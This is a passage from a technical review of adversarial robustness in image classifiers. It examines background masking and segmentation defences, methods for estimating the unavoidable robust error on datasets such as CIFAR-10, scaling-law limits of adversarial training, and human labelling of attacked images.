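
Tian and colleagues changed the test images but not the attacker's access to them. Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, changed both and retrained the network. Their idea came from MNIST, where rounding every pixel to black or white makes digit classifiers robust. They suspected that this works mainly because it removes the perturbation from the black background, and that removing the background of a photograph would have a similar effect.

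The experiments used two datasets. One had ten classes of object cut from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with hand-drawn object outlines, and shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The other had 43 classes of German road sign. VGG-19 networks were trained on whole images and on images with everything but the object set to black, then attacked with ten steps of projected gradient descent at an L∞ budget of 8/255. On the masked images, the attacker could change only the object.

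| Training | Images | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | whole | 79.46% | 2.28% | 98.04% | 18.69% |
| Ordinary | object only | 81.64% | 3.01% | 98.04% | 38.38% |
| Adversarial | whole | 61.51% | 30.80% | 89.54% | 55.25% |
| Adversarial | object only | 72.92% | 53.62% | 91.20% | 64.57% |

Masking the background raised the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained networks by 22.8 points on the COCO objects and 9.3 points on the signs. (The paper's conclusion gives 1.7 points for the signs, but that is the gain on clean images.) Masking hardly helped the undefended COCO network, because the object fills about 56% of the COCO images and an attacker can fool an undefended network by changing only that part.

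Vaishnavi and colleagues suggest that masking may help by giving the attacker fewer pixels. They cite a theoretical result that robustness to gradient-based attacks scales as 1/√*d* for an input with *d* values. Keeping 56% of the pixels would then improve robustness by a factor of 1.3, and keeping 25%, as on the road signs, by a factor of 2. Consistent with this scaling, masking helped the ordinary networks more on the signs, but it helped the adversarially trained networks more on the COCO objects.

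Another possibility is that adversarial training taught the model to use the objects' outlines. On a black fill, the contrast at most objects' edges is much larger than the attack budget, so the attacker cannot remove the silhouette. This would also explain why masking raised clean accuracy on COCO by 11 points after adversarial training but only 2 after ordinary training. The experiment cannot distinguish between the explanations because it tested neither whole images with a protected background nor masked images in which the attacker may also change the fill.

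Vaishnavi and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is also unknown whether masking made some classes harder to recognise. Boats might be harder to identify without the water around them, and dark motorcycles might blend into the black fill.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, came closer to separating the two operations. He took 1,000 images of the same ten COCO classes and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on each of three versions: the full image, the box around the object, and the object alone on a dark background. Clean accuracy was 66.9%, 78% and 80.3%, though with only 300 test images, the difference between the last two could easily be chance. Robustness was highest for the object alone, and it rose further when Borji removed the part of the perturbation that fell on the dark fill. Removing that part changes only which pixels the attacker can alter, so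 protecting the background does seem to help by itself. However, if he computed the full perturbation before removing that part, the attack was not optimised for the restriction, and the benefit is overstated.

The box is useful because it removes scenery without tracing the object's outline. In the earlier example with brighter scenery behind the animals, a box around the area where either animal could be would prevent the avoidable errors caused by the scenery, and would not reveal which animal was there. In photographs, though, cropping to the box and resizing also makes the object larger.

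In a simpler test in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Borji (2020) placed MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images on white noise. The networks did poorly under attack until he removed the background and restricted the attacker to the object. For the digits, adding an edge detector to this masking made the network almost perfectly robust. Digits are a favourable case because every stroke contrasts strongly with a black background.

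Vaishnavi and colleagues and Borji both describe their results as an upper bound on the benefit of masks, because their experiments assume a correct mask. The attacks in both papers were also fairly weak. Borji used one or five gradient steps, and stronger attacks would probably lower the accuracies. A classifier that has to find the object itself may therefore gain much less than these experiments suggest.

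### How masking can lower clean accuracy

Even a correct mask can do harm if the fill resembles the object. The white hare on snow would be about as faint on a white fill but conspicuous on a black fill. To prevent an attacker with a budget of 8/255 from erasing the outline, the fill must differ from the object's edge by more than 16 steps out of 255. No single grey level can guarantee this for every object.

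Masking also discards useful context, such as the brighter scenery in the earlier example. Losing that context matters most for faint objects, unless the mask compensates by revealing their outline.

A third problem is that networks rarely see blank regions during training. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting errors missingness bias. They blacked out 16 × 16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's answers. With half the patches gone, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Even with a quarter of the image black, most of the answers that changed were barely related to the original ones. This happened even when they removed the least important patches first, so lost information cannot be the main cause.

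A continuous fill around an object probably reduces a model's performance less than scattered patches do. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) found that blacking out random patches hurt a ResNet-50's performance more than blacking out the most important regions first. Those regions tend to be connected, while scattered black squares look more like a maze.

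Xiao and colleagues' ImageNet-9 results give a rough idea of how much each problem matters. Their ordinary ResNet-50 lost about 23 points when the background was black, but a network trained on random backgrounds scored about 12 points higher on the same images. So about 12 points of the loss seem to come from how the ordinary network was used to seeing objects, and the other 11 from the loss of context. These figures are approximate because the two networks learned from different images.

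Retraining on masked images reduces missingness bias, as Jain and colleagues showed by removing half the patches during training. Vaishnavi and colleagues also included masked images in training. Tian and colleagues did not retrain for white backgrounds, but clean accuracy on the cats did not fall, so any missingness bias was small or other effects outweighed it.

Some methods avoid the fill altogether. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes each as a separate unit, called a token. Jain and colleagues simply dropped the tokens for the unwanted patches, and the network mostly kept its original answers. Convolutional networks cannot skip a region in this way. Balasubramanian and Feizi instead apply the mask at every layer:

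1. They extend the visible region outwards by filling the adjoining masked cells with the average of their visible neighbours.
2. They run the layer on the result, so it never meets an abrupt edge between object and fill.
3. They pass on an updated mask, which marks every output that depended on at least one visible input.

With this method, a ResNet-50 remained more than 70% accurate on ImageNet with up to half the patches missing.

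Balasubramanian and Feizi also point out that the shape of a mask can reveal the class, which they treat as a flaw in experiments that test what a network relies on. For a low-contrast object under attack, the mask's shape may be the main source of the improvement from masking. Comparing their method with black fill on such objects would show how much of that improvement comes from the shape.

### Cropping photographs that networks get wrong

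Unmodified photographs can also mislead a classifier through their backgrounds. ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Researchers call these photographs natural adversarial examples, though no perturbation budget applies. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li et al., 2021) observes that the backgrounds in ImageNet-A are often larger, more cluttered or more unusual than those in ImageNet. One stingray, for example, was labelled "volcano".

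Li and colleagues cropped 7,373 photographs to boxes that volunteers had drawn around the objects. The ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.17%. Cropping also enlarges the object once the picture is resized, so they ran a second test that kept the object at roughly its original size. Accuracy in that test was 16.94%, and they attribute this part of the gain to removing the background and the rest to the larger object.

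The 16.94 points probably overstate the effect of the background. The ResNet-50 scored 0% only because the collection was limited to photographs it had misclassified, so almost any change to the pictures would correct some of those mistakes. Fine-tuning the same network on larger images, without cropping, raised its accuracy to 3.91%. EfficientNet-B7, a stronger network that was not used to select the photographs, improved from 38.09% to 49.29% with cropping, and a version trained partly on adversarial examples improved from 44.73% to 59.63%. Part of these gains comes from cropping making the object larger.

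Li and colleagues built ImageNet-A-Plus to study how classifiers perform when the background matters less. They dropped photographs with very small objects and those that the ResNet-50 recognised after cropping. They then cropped the remaining 3,286 so that the object filled about as much of the picture as is usual for its class. The EfficientNet-B7 trained partly on adversarial examples classified 49.57% of the cropped photographs correctly, up from 35.48% before cropping.

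With most of the background removed, the model still got half of its answers wrong, although people could recognise most of the objects. Two trained people correctly labelled 79.5% and 76.7% of a sample of 600 photographs, and both mislabelled only 47. Many of the model's remaining errors were therefore avoidable, and Li and colleagues attribute them to unusual poses, occlusion and misleading textures. The dataset does not measure how closely objects resemble their backgrounds, and cropping a photograph to a box around a camouflaged animal would not make the animal any easier to see.

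### Masks that a network has to find

Outside an experiment, no mask of the unattacked image is available, so a segmentation network, or segmenter, has to compute the mask from the attacked image. The segmenter and the classifier together form a single classifier, so the unavoidable robust error limits them too. In the two-shape model, no segmenter can recover the outlines if the contrast is 2ε or less.

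A mask from a second sensor, such as an infrared or depth camera, does not have this limit, as long as the attacker cannot also alter that sensor's image.

When the contrast is above 2ε, a segmenter could in principle help by removing misleading scenery. But it relies on differences in brightness, colour or texture between object and background, which are small when the two match. The program Vaishnavi and colleagues used to mask road signs relied on the sign being near the middle of the picture and contrasting sharply in colour with its surroundings. A camouflaged animal would not meet the colour condition. Even on signs, the program kept only about 25% of the pixels, which the researchers attribute to its imperfections.

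Segmenters can also be attacked, an objection that Tong and colleagues raise against defences that remove or blur the background. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which describes itself as the first rigorous study of the question, notes that segmenters usually build on the same architectures as image classifiers. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* later retested well-known models designed to be robust and found most of them far more sensitive to attack than their developers had reported. Different models failed under different attacks, so a test with one attack can easily miss a weakness.

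An attacker may not need access to the segmenter. *SegTrans* (2025) designed perturbations on one segmentation network and used them on others. Adversarial training of the target weakened the attack only slightly, and the average overlap between predicted and true masks stayed below 40%. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) attacked SAM 3 and SAM 3.1, recent models that outline whatever a prompt names. The attack reduced the overlap from about 70% on clean images to below 15%. Distorting the images before segmentation to try to disrupt the perturbation did not restore the overlap on attacked images, and it lowered the overlap on clean images to about 40%.

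A bad mask may not produce a wrong label, because a classifier may still recognise an object with a ragged outline. Researchers therefore test a whole defence with an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows every stage and designs the perturbation to change the final answer. Borji ran such an attack on a related design that classifies an image from its edges. When the design used a learned network to find the edges, an attack on the whole system at a perturbation size of 8/255 fooled it completely.

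The same perturbations mostly failed against Canny, a standard edge detector that outputs only "edge" or "no edge" for each pixel. This output provides no useful gradient, so the result alone could reflect a weak gradient-based attack. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, one version of the defence also withstood an attack that needs no gradients, which is better evidence. The defence still relies on the edges surviving the perturbation, which is reasonable to expect for a digit on a black background but doubtful for the hare's coat on snow.

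Part-based defences look for several pieces of an object instead of one outline. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (2022) introduced ROCK, a model that segments an object into its parts, then uses them to classify it. The paper tested ROCK against five adaptive attacks, transferred perturbations, and attacks that query the model repeatedly. These tests were more thorough than those in the experiments with ready-made masks, and they support the claim that segmentation can make a classifier more robust.

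However, the evidence covers a narrow range of images. According to *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026), ROCK and a similar defence were tested only on small datasets whose objects divide easily into parts, and the second defence distinguished only 11 broad categories. Such objects are very different from an animal whose markings break up its body. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* trained a network to produce its own masks and found that this made a classifier more accurate on swapped backgrounds, but coping with a new background is a different challenge from resisting an attacker who targets the mask.

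Tong and colleagues use masks only during training. At test time the classifier receives the whole image, so there is no segmenter to attack. They train it on images with a small perturbation on the object and a large one on the background, which discourages it from relying on the background. The resulting networks withstood attacks with large background perturbations better than standard adversarially trained ones, and did about as well against ordinary attacks. This training can reduce failures that come from the background, but it cannot restore an outline that the attacker has erased.

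## Estimating the unavoidable error on real image sets

The two-shape model shows when an attacker can erase the difference between two classes, but not how often photographs of different classes come that close together, which has to be measured. Researchers have used three methods to estimate the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10, and the results differ widely. Counting collisions between images gives zero at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Measuring how far a classifier's mistakes spread gives 18% or 29% at the same budget, depending on how often the classifier errs without an attack. Estimating the density of each class gives 32.5% at a budget of only 2/255. The results differ largely because each method rests on different assumptions about images outside the dataset.

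### Counting collisions

The matching method applies the 2ε condition directly to a collection of images. Suppose the collection holds five hares and five foxes, and the L∞ budget is 8/255. For each pair, the table gives the largest difference between corresponding pixel values, in units of 1/255.

| | Fox 1 | Fox 2 | Fox 3 | Fox 4 | Fox 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare 1 | 12 | 15 | 40 | 33 | 52 |
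| Hare 2 | 27 | 9 | 38 | 50 | 45 |
| Hare 3 | 35 | 14 | 29 | 48 | 60 |
| Hare 4 | 58 | 31 | 22 | 39 | 44 |
| Hare 5 | 41 | 63 | 36 | 25 | 30 |

Four pairs differ by 16 steps or less, so they collide: hare 1 with foxes 1 and 2, and fox 2 with hares 2 and 3. The largest set of colliding pairs that uses no image twice, called a maximum matching, contains two pairs, such as hare 1 with fox 1 and hare 2 with fox 2. Under attack, every classifier gets at least one image wrong in each matched pair, so the lowest possible error is 2 in 10, or 20%.

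A classifier can reach this limit. Every colliding pair includes hare 1 or fox 2, so a classifier that gives up on those two images can get the other eight right. This works for any two classes, because the largest matching always has as many pairs as the smallest set of images that touches every collision. Bhagoji and colleagues note that for finite collections their general formula is essentially this result, the Kőnig–Egerváry theorem. With two equally large classes, it becomes

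$$R_\varepsilon^*=\frac{M}{n},$$

where *M* is the number of pairs in the largest matching and *n* is the total number of images.

They computed this for 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table compares the results with the budgets at which defences still worked.

| Dataset | Classes | Lowest error is zero up to (L∞) | Defences worked up to (L∞) | Adversarial training converged up to (L2) |
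|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3s and 7s | about 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | dresses and sneakers | about 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | cats and horses | about 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

At an L∞ budget of 0.5, any two images can be perturbed into the same image, and the lowest possible error jumps to 50%. Below that budget, this is rarely possible for images from different classes in MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error is still zero at six times the standard budget of 8/255.

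These zeros also reflect how well separated the classes are. In all four million possible pairs of a cat and a horse, the images were at least about 0.4 apart, meaning that at least one colour value differed by roughly 100 steps or more. Under L2 budgets, the trained networks made more mistakes than the minimum even where training converged.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, it is no longer enough to count pairs. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the method by also recording larger groups of images, each from a different class, that an attacker can turn into one and the same picture. If *q*ᵢ is the probability that the classifier labels image *i* correctly under attack, the highest possible robust accuracy on *n* equally weighted images is

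$$\max_{q\ge 0}\;\frac1n\sum_i q_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in S}q_i\le 1\;\text{ for every group } S .$$

The constraint holds because the classifier receives the same picture whichever image in the group it came from, and its probabilities for the different labels cannot sum to more than 1. Each single image also counts as a group, so every *q*ᵢ is at most 1.

Suppose images of a hare, a fox and a stoat collide in pairs, but no picture is within ε of all three. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible animals is right half the time. If one picture is within ε of all three, no classifier can average more than one in three. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same picture gets only one in three right in either case, so guessing at random can help when there are more than two classes.

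Under an L2 budget, images that all collide in pairs may not share a common picture. For example, three images at equal L2 distances from one another collide in pairs when that distance is at most 2ε, but share a common picture only when it is at most about 1.73ε. Under an L∞ budget, images that all collide in pairs always share a common picture. Setting each pixel halfway between its highest and lowest values across the images produces one.

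The larger groups mattered little on real images. At an L2 budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four in the CIFAR-10 training set, but including them did not change the lower bound on the error. At small budgets, they also calculated an upper bound on the lowest possible error, which was nearly equal to the lower bound.

Trained networks had much higher error than the lowest possible. On a three-class task with planes, birds and ships, an adversarially trained network misclassified about 60% of the images at an L2 budget where the lowest possible error was near zero. Guessing would misclassify 67%. Larger networks helped slightly at small budgets and not at all at larger ones. The best certified CIFAR-10 classifiers had errors of 60% at an L2 budget of 1 and 80% at a budget of 2, which are two and four times the standard budget. The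 lowest possible error on the training images was zero at both.

These bounds apply to the error rate, but training usually minimises a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* extends the approach to such losses, so researchers can compare a network's training loss with a lower bound on the same loss.

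### Why a sample hides collisions

The matching method gives the lowest possible error for one particular collection of images, which can be much lower than the lowest possible error for the distribution they came from. These zeros therefore do not establish that nearly all the robust error on CIFAR-10 is defence failure.

In the two-shape model, with a contrast of 0.06 and noise of 0.1, the noise makes collisions between sampled pictures extremely rare. For a randomly chosen hare and fox to collide at a budget of 8/255, their values must be within 16 steps of each other in all 100 pixels where the shapes differ. The probability is about 0.315 for one pixel and about 1 in 10⁵⁰ for all 100, so expecting even one collision would take around 10²⁵ pictures of each animal. With 2,000 of each, the matching method would almost certainly report a lowest error of zero, although every classifier is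 at chance on new pictures at this budget.

The matching method's estimate is, on average, at or below the true minimum error, because the classifier that is best on a given sample does at least as well on that sample as the classifier that is best for the whole distribution. A high estimate is therefore strong evidence of unavoidable error, but an estimate of zero is weak evidence that there is none.

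Bhagoji and colleagues tested their trained networks on the same training images they used for the matching. The gap between the networks' error and the minimum therefore proves that adversarial training fails to fit its own training set, which is also how Dai and colleagues interpret it. But a classifier could reach the minimum just by memorising those images, so the result does not prove that a better defence could close the gap on new photographs.

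Zhang and Sun discuss the related objection that classes in real datasets are too well separated for much of the error to be unavoidable. They reply that taking or compressing a picture loses information, and that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 images gave uncertain labels to more than a third of them. This is a good reason to doubt that the true minimum error is exactly zero, but it is little help in estimating how large that minimum is. An image that 49 people call a cat and one calls a dog counts as uncertain, although its Bayes error may be only 2%.

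### How far mistakes spread

The second method starts from the mistakes a classifier makes without an attack. If a classifier mislabels every image in some region, an attacker succeeds on any image within ε of that region. In some high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any region that is not tiny, a property called concentration of measure. A classifier with a clean error of 1% could then be wrong on almost every image under attack, however it was trained.

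Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested whether real images behave this way. They looked for the region *E* that contains at least a share α of the images but has the fewest images within ε of it:

$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\min_{E}\;\Pr[x\in E_\varepsilon]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr[x\in E]\ge\alpha .$$

Here $E_\varepsilon$ is *E* together with everything within ε of it. Nobody can check every possible region, so they restricted the search to simple shapes. For L∞ budgets it works as follows:

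1. Rank the training images by their distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, so that images in crowded areas come first.
2. Sort the most crowded images into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the region of mistakes. The share of images there is the clean error.
4. Move every side of each box inwards by ε. The share of images outside the smaller boxes is the error under attack.
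5. Change how many images the boxes cover until the clean error is close to α, and use the number of boxes that gives the lowest error under attack on test images.

They also proved that the estimate approaches the true value of *h* as the numbers of images and boxes grow together. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 test images with α = 5%.

| L∞ budget | Clean error | Error under attack |
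|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5.72% | 8.13% |
| 4/255 | 6.05% | 13.66% |
| 8/255 | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| 16/255 | 5.28% | 28.83% |

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a higher clean error, 12.7%, so Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for a larger region to make the comparison fairer. They found one with a clean error of 14.22% and an error of 29.21% under attack at 8/255, compared with 52.96% for the network. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the errors under attack were much closer, at 8.28% for the region and 10.7% for the network. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.49, close to the standard one, the attack raised the region's error only from 5.14% to 5.83%.

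They concluded that concentration cannot be the only reason why CIFAR-10 networks are vulnerable. The evidence supports this, but a CIFAR-10 classifier might still have an error below 29%. That figure is an upper estimate of the error that concentration forces on a classifier, because a search over more shapes might find a region with a lower error under attack. The estimate could also be too high or too low because it comes from a finite number of images. At 8/255 in the table above, the error under attack was 13.69% on the training images and 18.13% on the test images, because the boxes fitted the training images better.

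Mahloujifar and colleagues also define a successful attack differently. They compare the classifier's answer with the correct label of the perturbed picture, whereas robust accuracy uses the label of the original. If an attacker turns a picture of a hare into a perfect picture of a fox and the classifier answers "fox", they count no error. Their method therefore leaves out the collisions that the matching method counts. Under their definition, a classifier with no clean error would also have no error under attack, however faint the animals were.

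### Adding label uncertainty

The search for a region of mistakes does not use the labels. It puts boxes around crowded areas, so the region it finds consists of unusual images, whether or not they are hard to classify. A real classifier is more likely to make mistakes on images whose label is doubtful, such as a picture that could show a cat or a dog.

One refinement is to consider only regions where the labels are uncertain enough. If *u*(*x*) measures how much people disagree about image *x*, the search gains a second condition:

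$$\Pr[x\in E]\ge\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[u(x)\mid x\in E]\ge\gamma .$$

Fewer regions now qualify, so the lowest error under attack can only stay the same or rise. The extra condition changes little if the doubtful images are far from most other images, but the minimum may be much higher if they lie between two crowded classes, where an attacker can reach them from many ordinary images.

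This brings the estimate closer to the mistakes of real classifiers, but it still depends on an assumed clean error and requires several people to label each image. For faint objects, these labels would be informative in themselves, because viewers who cannot see the animal should disagree about what it is.

### Estimating a density for each class

Zhang and Sun tried to fill the gaps between the sampled images. Their method treats each class as a cloud of possible pictures and works out how much the clouds overlap once an attacker can move each picture by ε. It has four steps:

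1. Place a smooth bump around every training image and average the bumps within each class. This is called kernel density estimation, and the width of the bumps is the bandwidth.
2. Blur each cloud by moving every picture at random within the budget.
3. Give every point the label of the likeliest class there. Count a blurred picture as lost if a point with a different label lies within ε of it.
4. For the remaining pictures, add the probability that the likeliest label is wrong.

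If *q* is the blurred distribution and *K* is the set of points within ε of a change of label, the resulting error is

$$\zeta=\int_K q(x)\,dx+\int_{x\notin K}\big(1-\max_k q(y=k\mid x)\big)\,q(x)\,dx .$$

For CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 2/255, the estimated unavoidable error leaves a robust accuracy of 67.49%, which Zhang and Sun present as an upper bound for every classifier. As support, they note that certified accuracy at this budget rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. On Moons, a synthetic dataset of two-dimensional points whose distribution they know exactly, their upper bound was 85.72% and their certified network reached 84.24%.

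Accuracy under a strong attack is a more demanding test of the ceiling than certified accuracy, which may be low only because the proof method is loose. A CIFAR-10 model from 2024 scored 73.71% under attack at 8/255, four times the budget for which the ceiling was estimated at 67.49%. Zhang and Sun found that the ceiling falls as the budget grows, so it should be even lower at 8/255.

If the ceiling holds, the attack must have missed an adversarial example within 2/255 for at least 6% of the test images, or more than 600, even though it could change each value four times as much. This is possible, so the score does not strictly disprove the ceiling, but it seems unlikely enough to justify checking the calculation for a mistake.

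### From the worst change to an average one

Zhang and Sun start with a correct formula for robust accuracy. It averages the classifier's correctness over all changes within the budget, then rounds down, so an image counts only if the average is 1. But their proof then wrongly ignores the rounding and treats the formula as a plain average, which is a convolution of the distribution with the set of allowed changes.

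A random change can't do more harm than the worst one, so the Bayes error of the blurred distribution is never higher than the unavoidable robust error. It is a valid, though often weak, lower bound, so blurring alone would not produce a ceiling that is too low. Zhang and Sun report the blurred Bayes error for two synthetic datasets but not for CIFAR-10. On Moons, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%, while their final estimate of the unavoidable error was 14.28%.

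Most of that increase comes from the third step, which can count errors that a classifier could avoid. Suppose a picture has a single pixel, with a value of 100 for every hare and 120 for every fox, and the budget is 8 steps. An attacked hare has a value between 92 and 108, and an attacked fox between 112 and 128. A cut-off at 110 labels every attacked picture correctly, so the unavoidable error is zero. In the density method, the blurred hares are spread evenly from 92 to 108, and the quarter of them above 104 are within 8 steps of the blurred foxes. Likewise, a quarter of the blurred foxes are within 8 steps of the blurred hares. The method reports an unavoidable error of 25% because it lets the attacker use the budget twice.

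The third step also assumes that the best classifier under attack puts its boundaries where the most likely class changes, which can be badly wrong. In the earlier example with 900 faint pixels and 4 strong ones, the lowest possible error under attack was 0.9%, but the best rule for clean pictures had an error of 36%. Blurring hardly changes which class is most likely there, so the density method would give an unavoidable error of about 36% and a "ceiling" of about 64% on robust accuracy, although a classifier can reach 99.1%.

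Zhang and Sun also computed a stricter score, which counts an image only if the classifier gives every sampled picture near it that picture's own correct label. On Moons, the certified network's score fell from 84.24% to less than 10⁻⁷ as they added test points, because one nearby picture with a different label is enough to make an image fail. They suggest that such results may call for a different definition of robustness. The matching method avoids this problem because it allows the best classifier to fail on the stray image alone.

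### What the bandwidth assumes

Even if the formula for the error were correct, the estimated densities would be a weak point. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and each image has 3,072 values. So few images leave almost all of the space empty, and the bandwidth determines how far the estimate spreads density around each one. Zhang and Sun do not state the bandwidth they used for CIFAR-10 or how they computed the integrals in 3,072 dimensions. The tools they list include a routine for double integrals, which suits their two-dimensional datasets.

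Smoothing a collection with Gaussian bumps has the same effect as adding camera noise to it. In the two-shape model with no noise, 100 differing pixels and a contrast of 0.08, the unavoidable robust error is zero because the contrast is above the threshold for a budget of 8/255. Smoothing with a bandwidth of 0.1 turns each class into a cloud with noise of 0.1, and this alone raises the lowest error under attack to 19%.

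With very narrow bumps, the clouds barely overlap, so the estimate approaches the one from the sample alone, and the same collisions stay hidden. Wide bumps put probability on pictures that may never occur, such as blends of a cat and a ship, and create collisions there. An intermediate bandwidth may give the right answer, but the images alone are not enough to identify it. Repeating the calculation with several bandwidths would at least show whether the 67.49% figure is stable.

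### Applying the methods to faint objects

Bhagoji et al., Dai et al., Mahloujifar et al., and Zhang and Sun report results for whole datasets or whole classes. None sorted the images by object-background contrast, so their results do not show whether the unavoidable error is higher for low-contrast objects.

The density method is poorly suited to testing whether the unavoidable error rises as objects become fainter, because its estimate would rise even if no images of different classes collided. A low-contrast subset has fewer images and so needs wider bumps, and the extra smoothing blurs small differences the most. In the noise-free two-shape model with a bandwidth of 0.1, the method would estimate the lowest error under attack as 3% at a contrast of 0.10 and 19% at 0.08, although the true value is zero for both.

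The matching method tends to underestimate the unavoidable error, which is the safer direction. If a researcher found many collisions among photographs of faint hares and foxes, and had ruled out duplicate pictures with conflicting labels, some of the robust error would have to be unavoidable. But the researcher would probably find none, even if both animals were completely invisible. Two photographs taken in different places differ in their rocks, shadows and noise, and a single pixel that differs by more than 16 steps prevents a collision at 8/255.

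A researcher could avoid this by making the pairs in advance instead of searching for them. They could take photographs of empty snow and make two versions of each, one with a hare and one with a fox, keeping everything else identical, including the noise. They would then count the pairs whose two images differ by at most 2ε. Half the fraction of such pairs is a lower bound on the unavoidable robust error, because the exact formula takes the maximum over all possible pairings and this pairing is one of them. If 300 of 1,000 pairs are that close, every classifier has an error of at least about 15% under attack, with a standard error of 0.7 points.

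Fixing the pairs in advance also removes the need for 10²⁵ pictures, because each pair can be checked directly to see whether the attacker can erase the difference between the animals. Repeating the count at several contrasts would show how the bound changes as the animals become fainter. The result would apply only to a collection where both animals are equally likely on every background.

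## Human accuracy as a yardstick

None of these methods gives a reliable figure for the unavoidable error on real photographs, so researchers often ask people to name the object in the perturbed image instead. If people still can, the classifier's mistake looks like a defence failure, but if they can't, the attacker may have erased the object.

People are a natural reference because the labels came from people, and the usual definition of an adversarial example requires the picture to keep looking like its original class. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), 349 people read original and altered MNIST digits, and could still read most of the altered ones. That early attack targeted undefended networks. To fool a robust network, an attacker may have to change what the picture appears to show.

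### Scaling up adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, wanted to know why the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 71% at 8/255 when clean accuracy was close to 100%. The networks might simply have been too small, or had too few training images. To find out, they adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted a formula to the loss:

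$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training images. The other letters are constants, though *B* and *E* depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither changes *E*. For perfect synthetic images, *E* is 0.48 in one version of the fit and 0.52 in another, which corresponds to accuracy levelling off near 90%.

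The fit also showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount, a network with less than a third of the parameters scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about one point more than the record holder. The largest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained scored 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%, and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that reaching the plateau would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time.

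An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude is fragile, and this one covers only one family of networks trained in one way. Even if it is right, it gives only an upper bound on the unavoidable error. If a network reached 90% accuracy, the unavoidable error would be at most 10%, but another method might do better.

So far, no network has clearly beaten the one that still ranks first on the RobustBench leaderboard, at 73.71%. MeanSparse, a modification of that network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) nevertheless quotes the 75.28%. Its survey of the leaderboard found 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks for this perturbation budget, none published after 2024.

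Newer claims from outside the leaderboard are hard to compare. *NADD* (2026) cleans the image with a diffusion model before classifying it. It beats adversarial training under AutoAttack but does worse under projected gradient descent, and its robustness should be judged by the lower score. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports improving several leading networks by replacing their last step with a comparison of distances. Ordinary gradient attacks don't work on the new step because its decisions change abruptly, so Wang had to design a new attack to test it.

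### Perturbed images that people misread

AutoAttack fooled the network with 73.71% robust accuracy on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team labelled all the attacked images, marking each answer as high or low confidence, and then did the same for the clean versions. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images, without training for the task.

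GPT-4 gave the original label to 44% of the attacked images, and the average person did so for about 64%. If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

Bartoldson and colleagues argue that many of the remaining images no longer show their labelled class. They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. They called the other 727 invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most raters gave the same wrong answer, as if a horse had become a different animal. The rest showed nothing clearly. Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving invalid images out of the benchmark, which changes the scores.

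| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Network's correct answers plus the average person's | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The network's score in the first row is a little too high. People checked only the images the network got wrong, so removing invalid ones could only raise its score. Some of the 7,371 images they didn't check may also be invalid.

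The attack also doesn't account for all the human error. People scored 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, which puts their clean accuracy at 85% or 89%, depending on whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. So about 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points of human error would probably have occurred without an attack.

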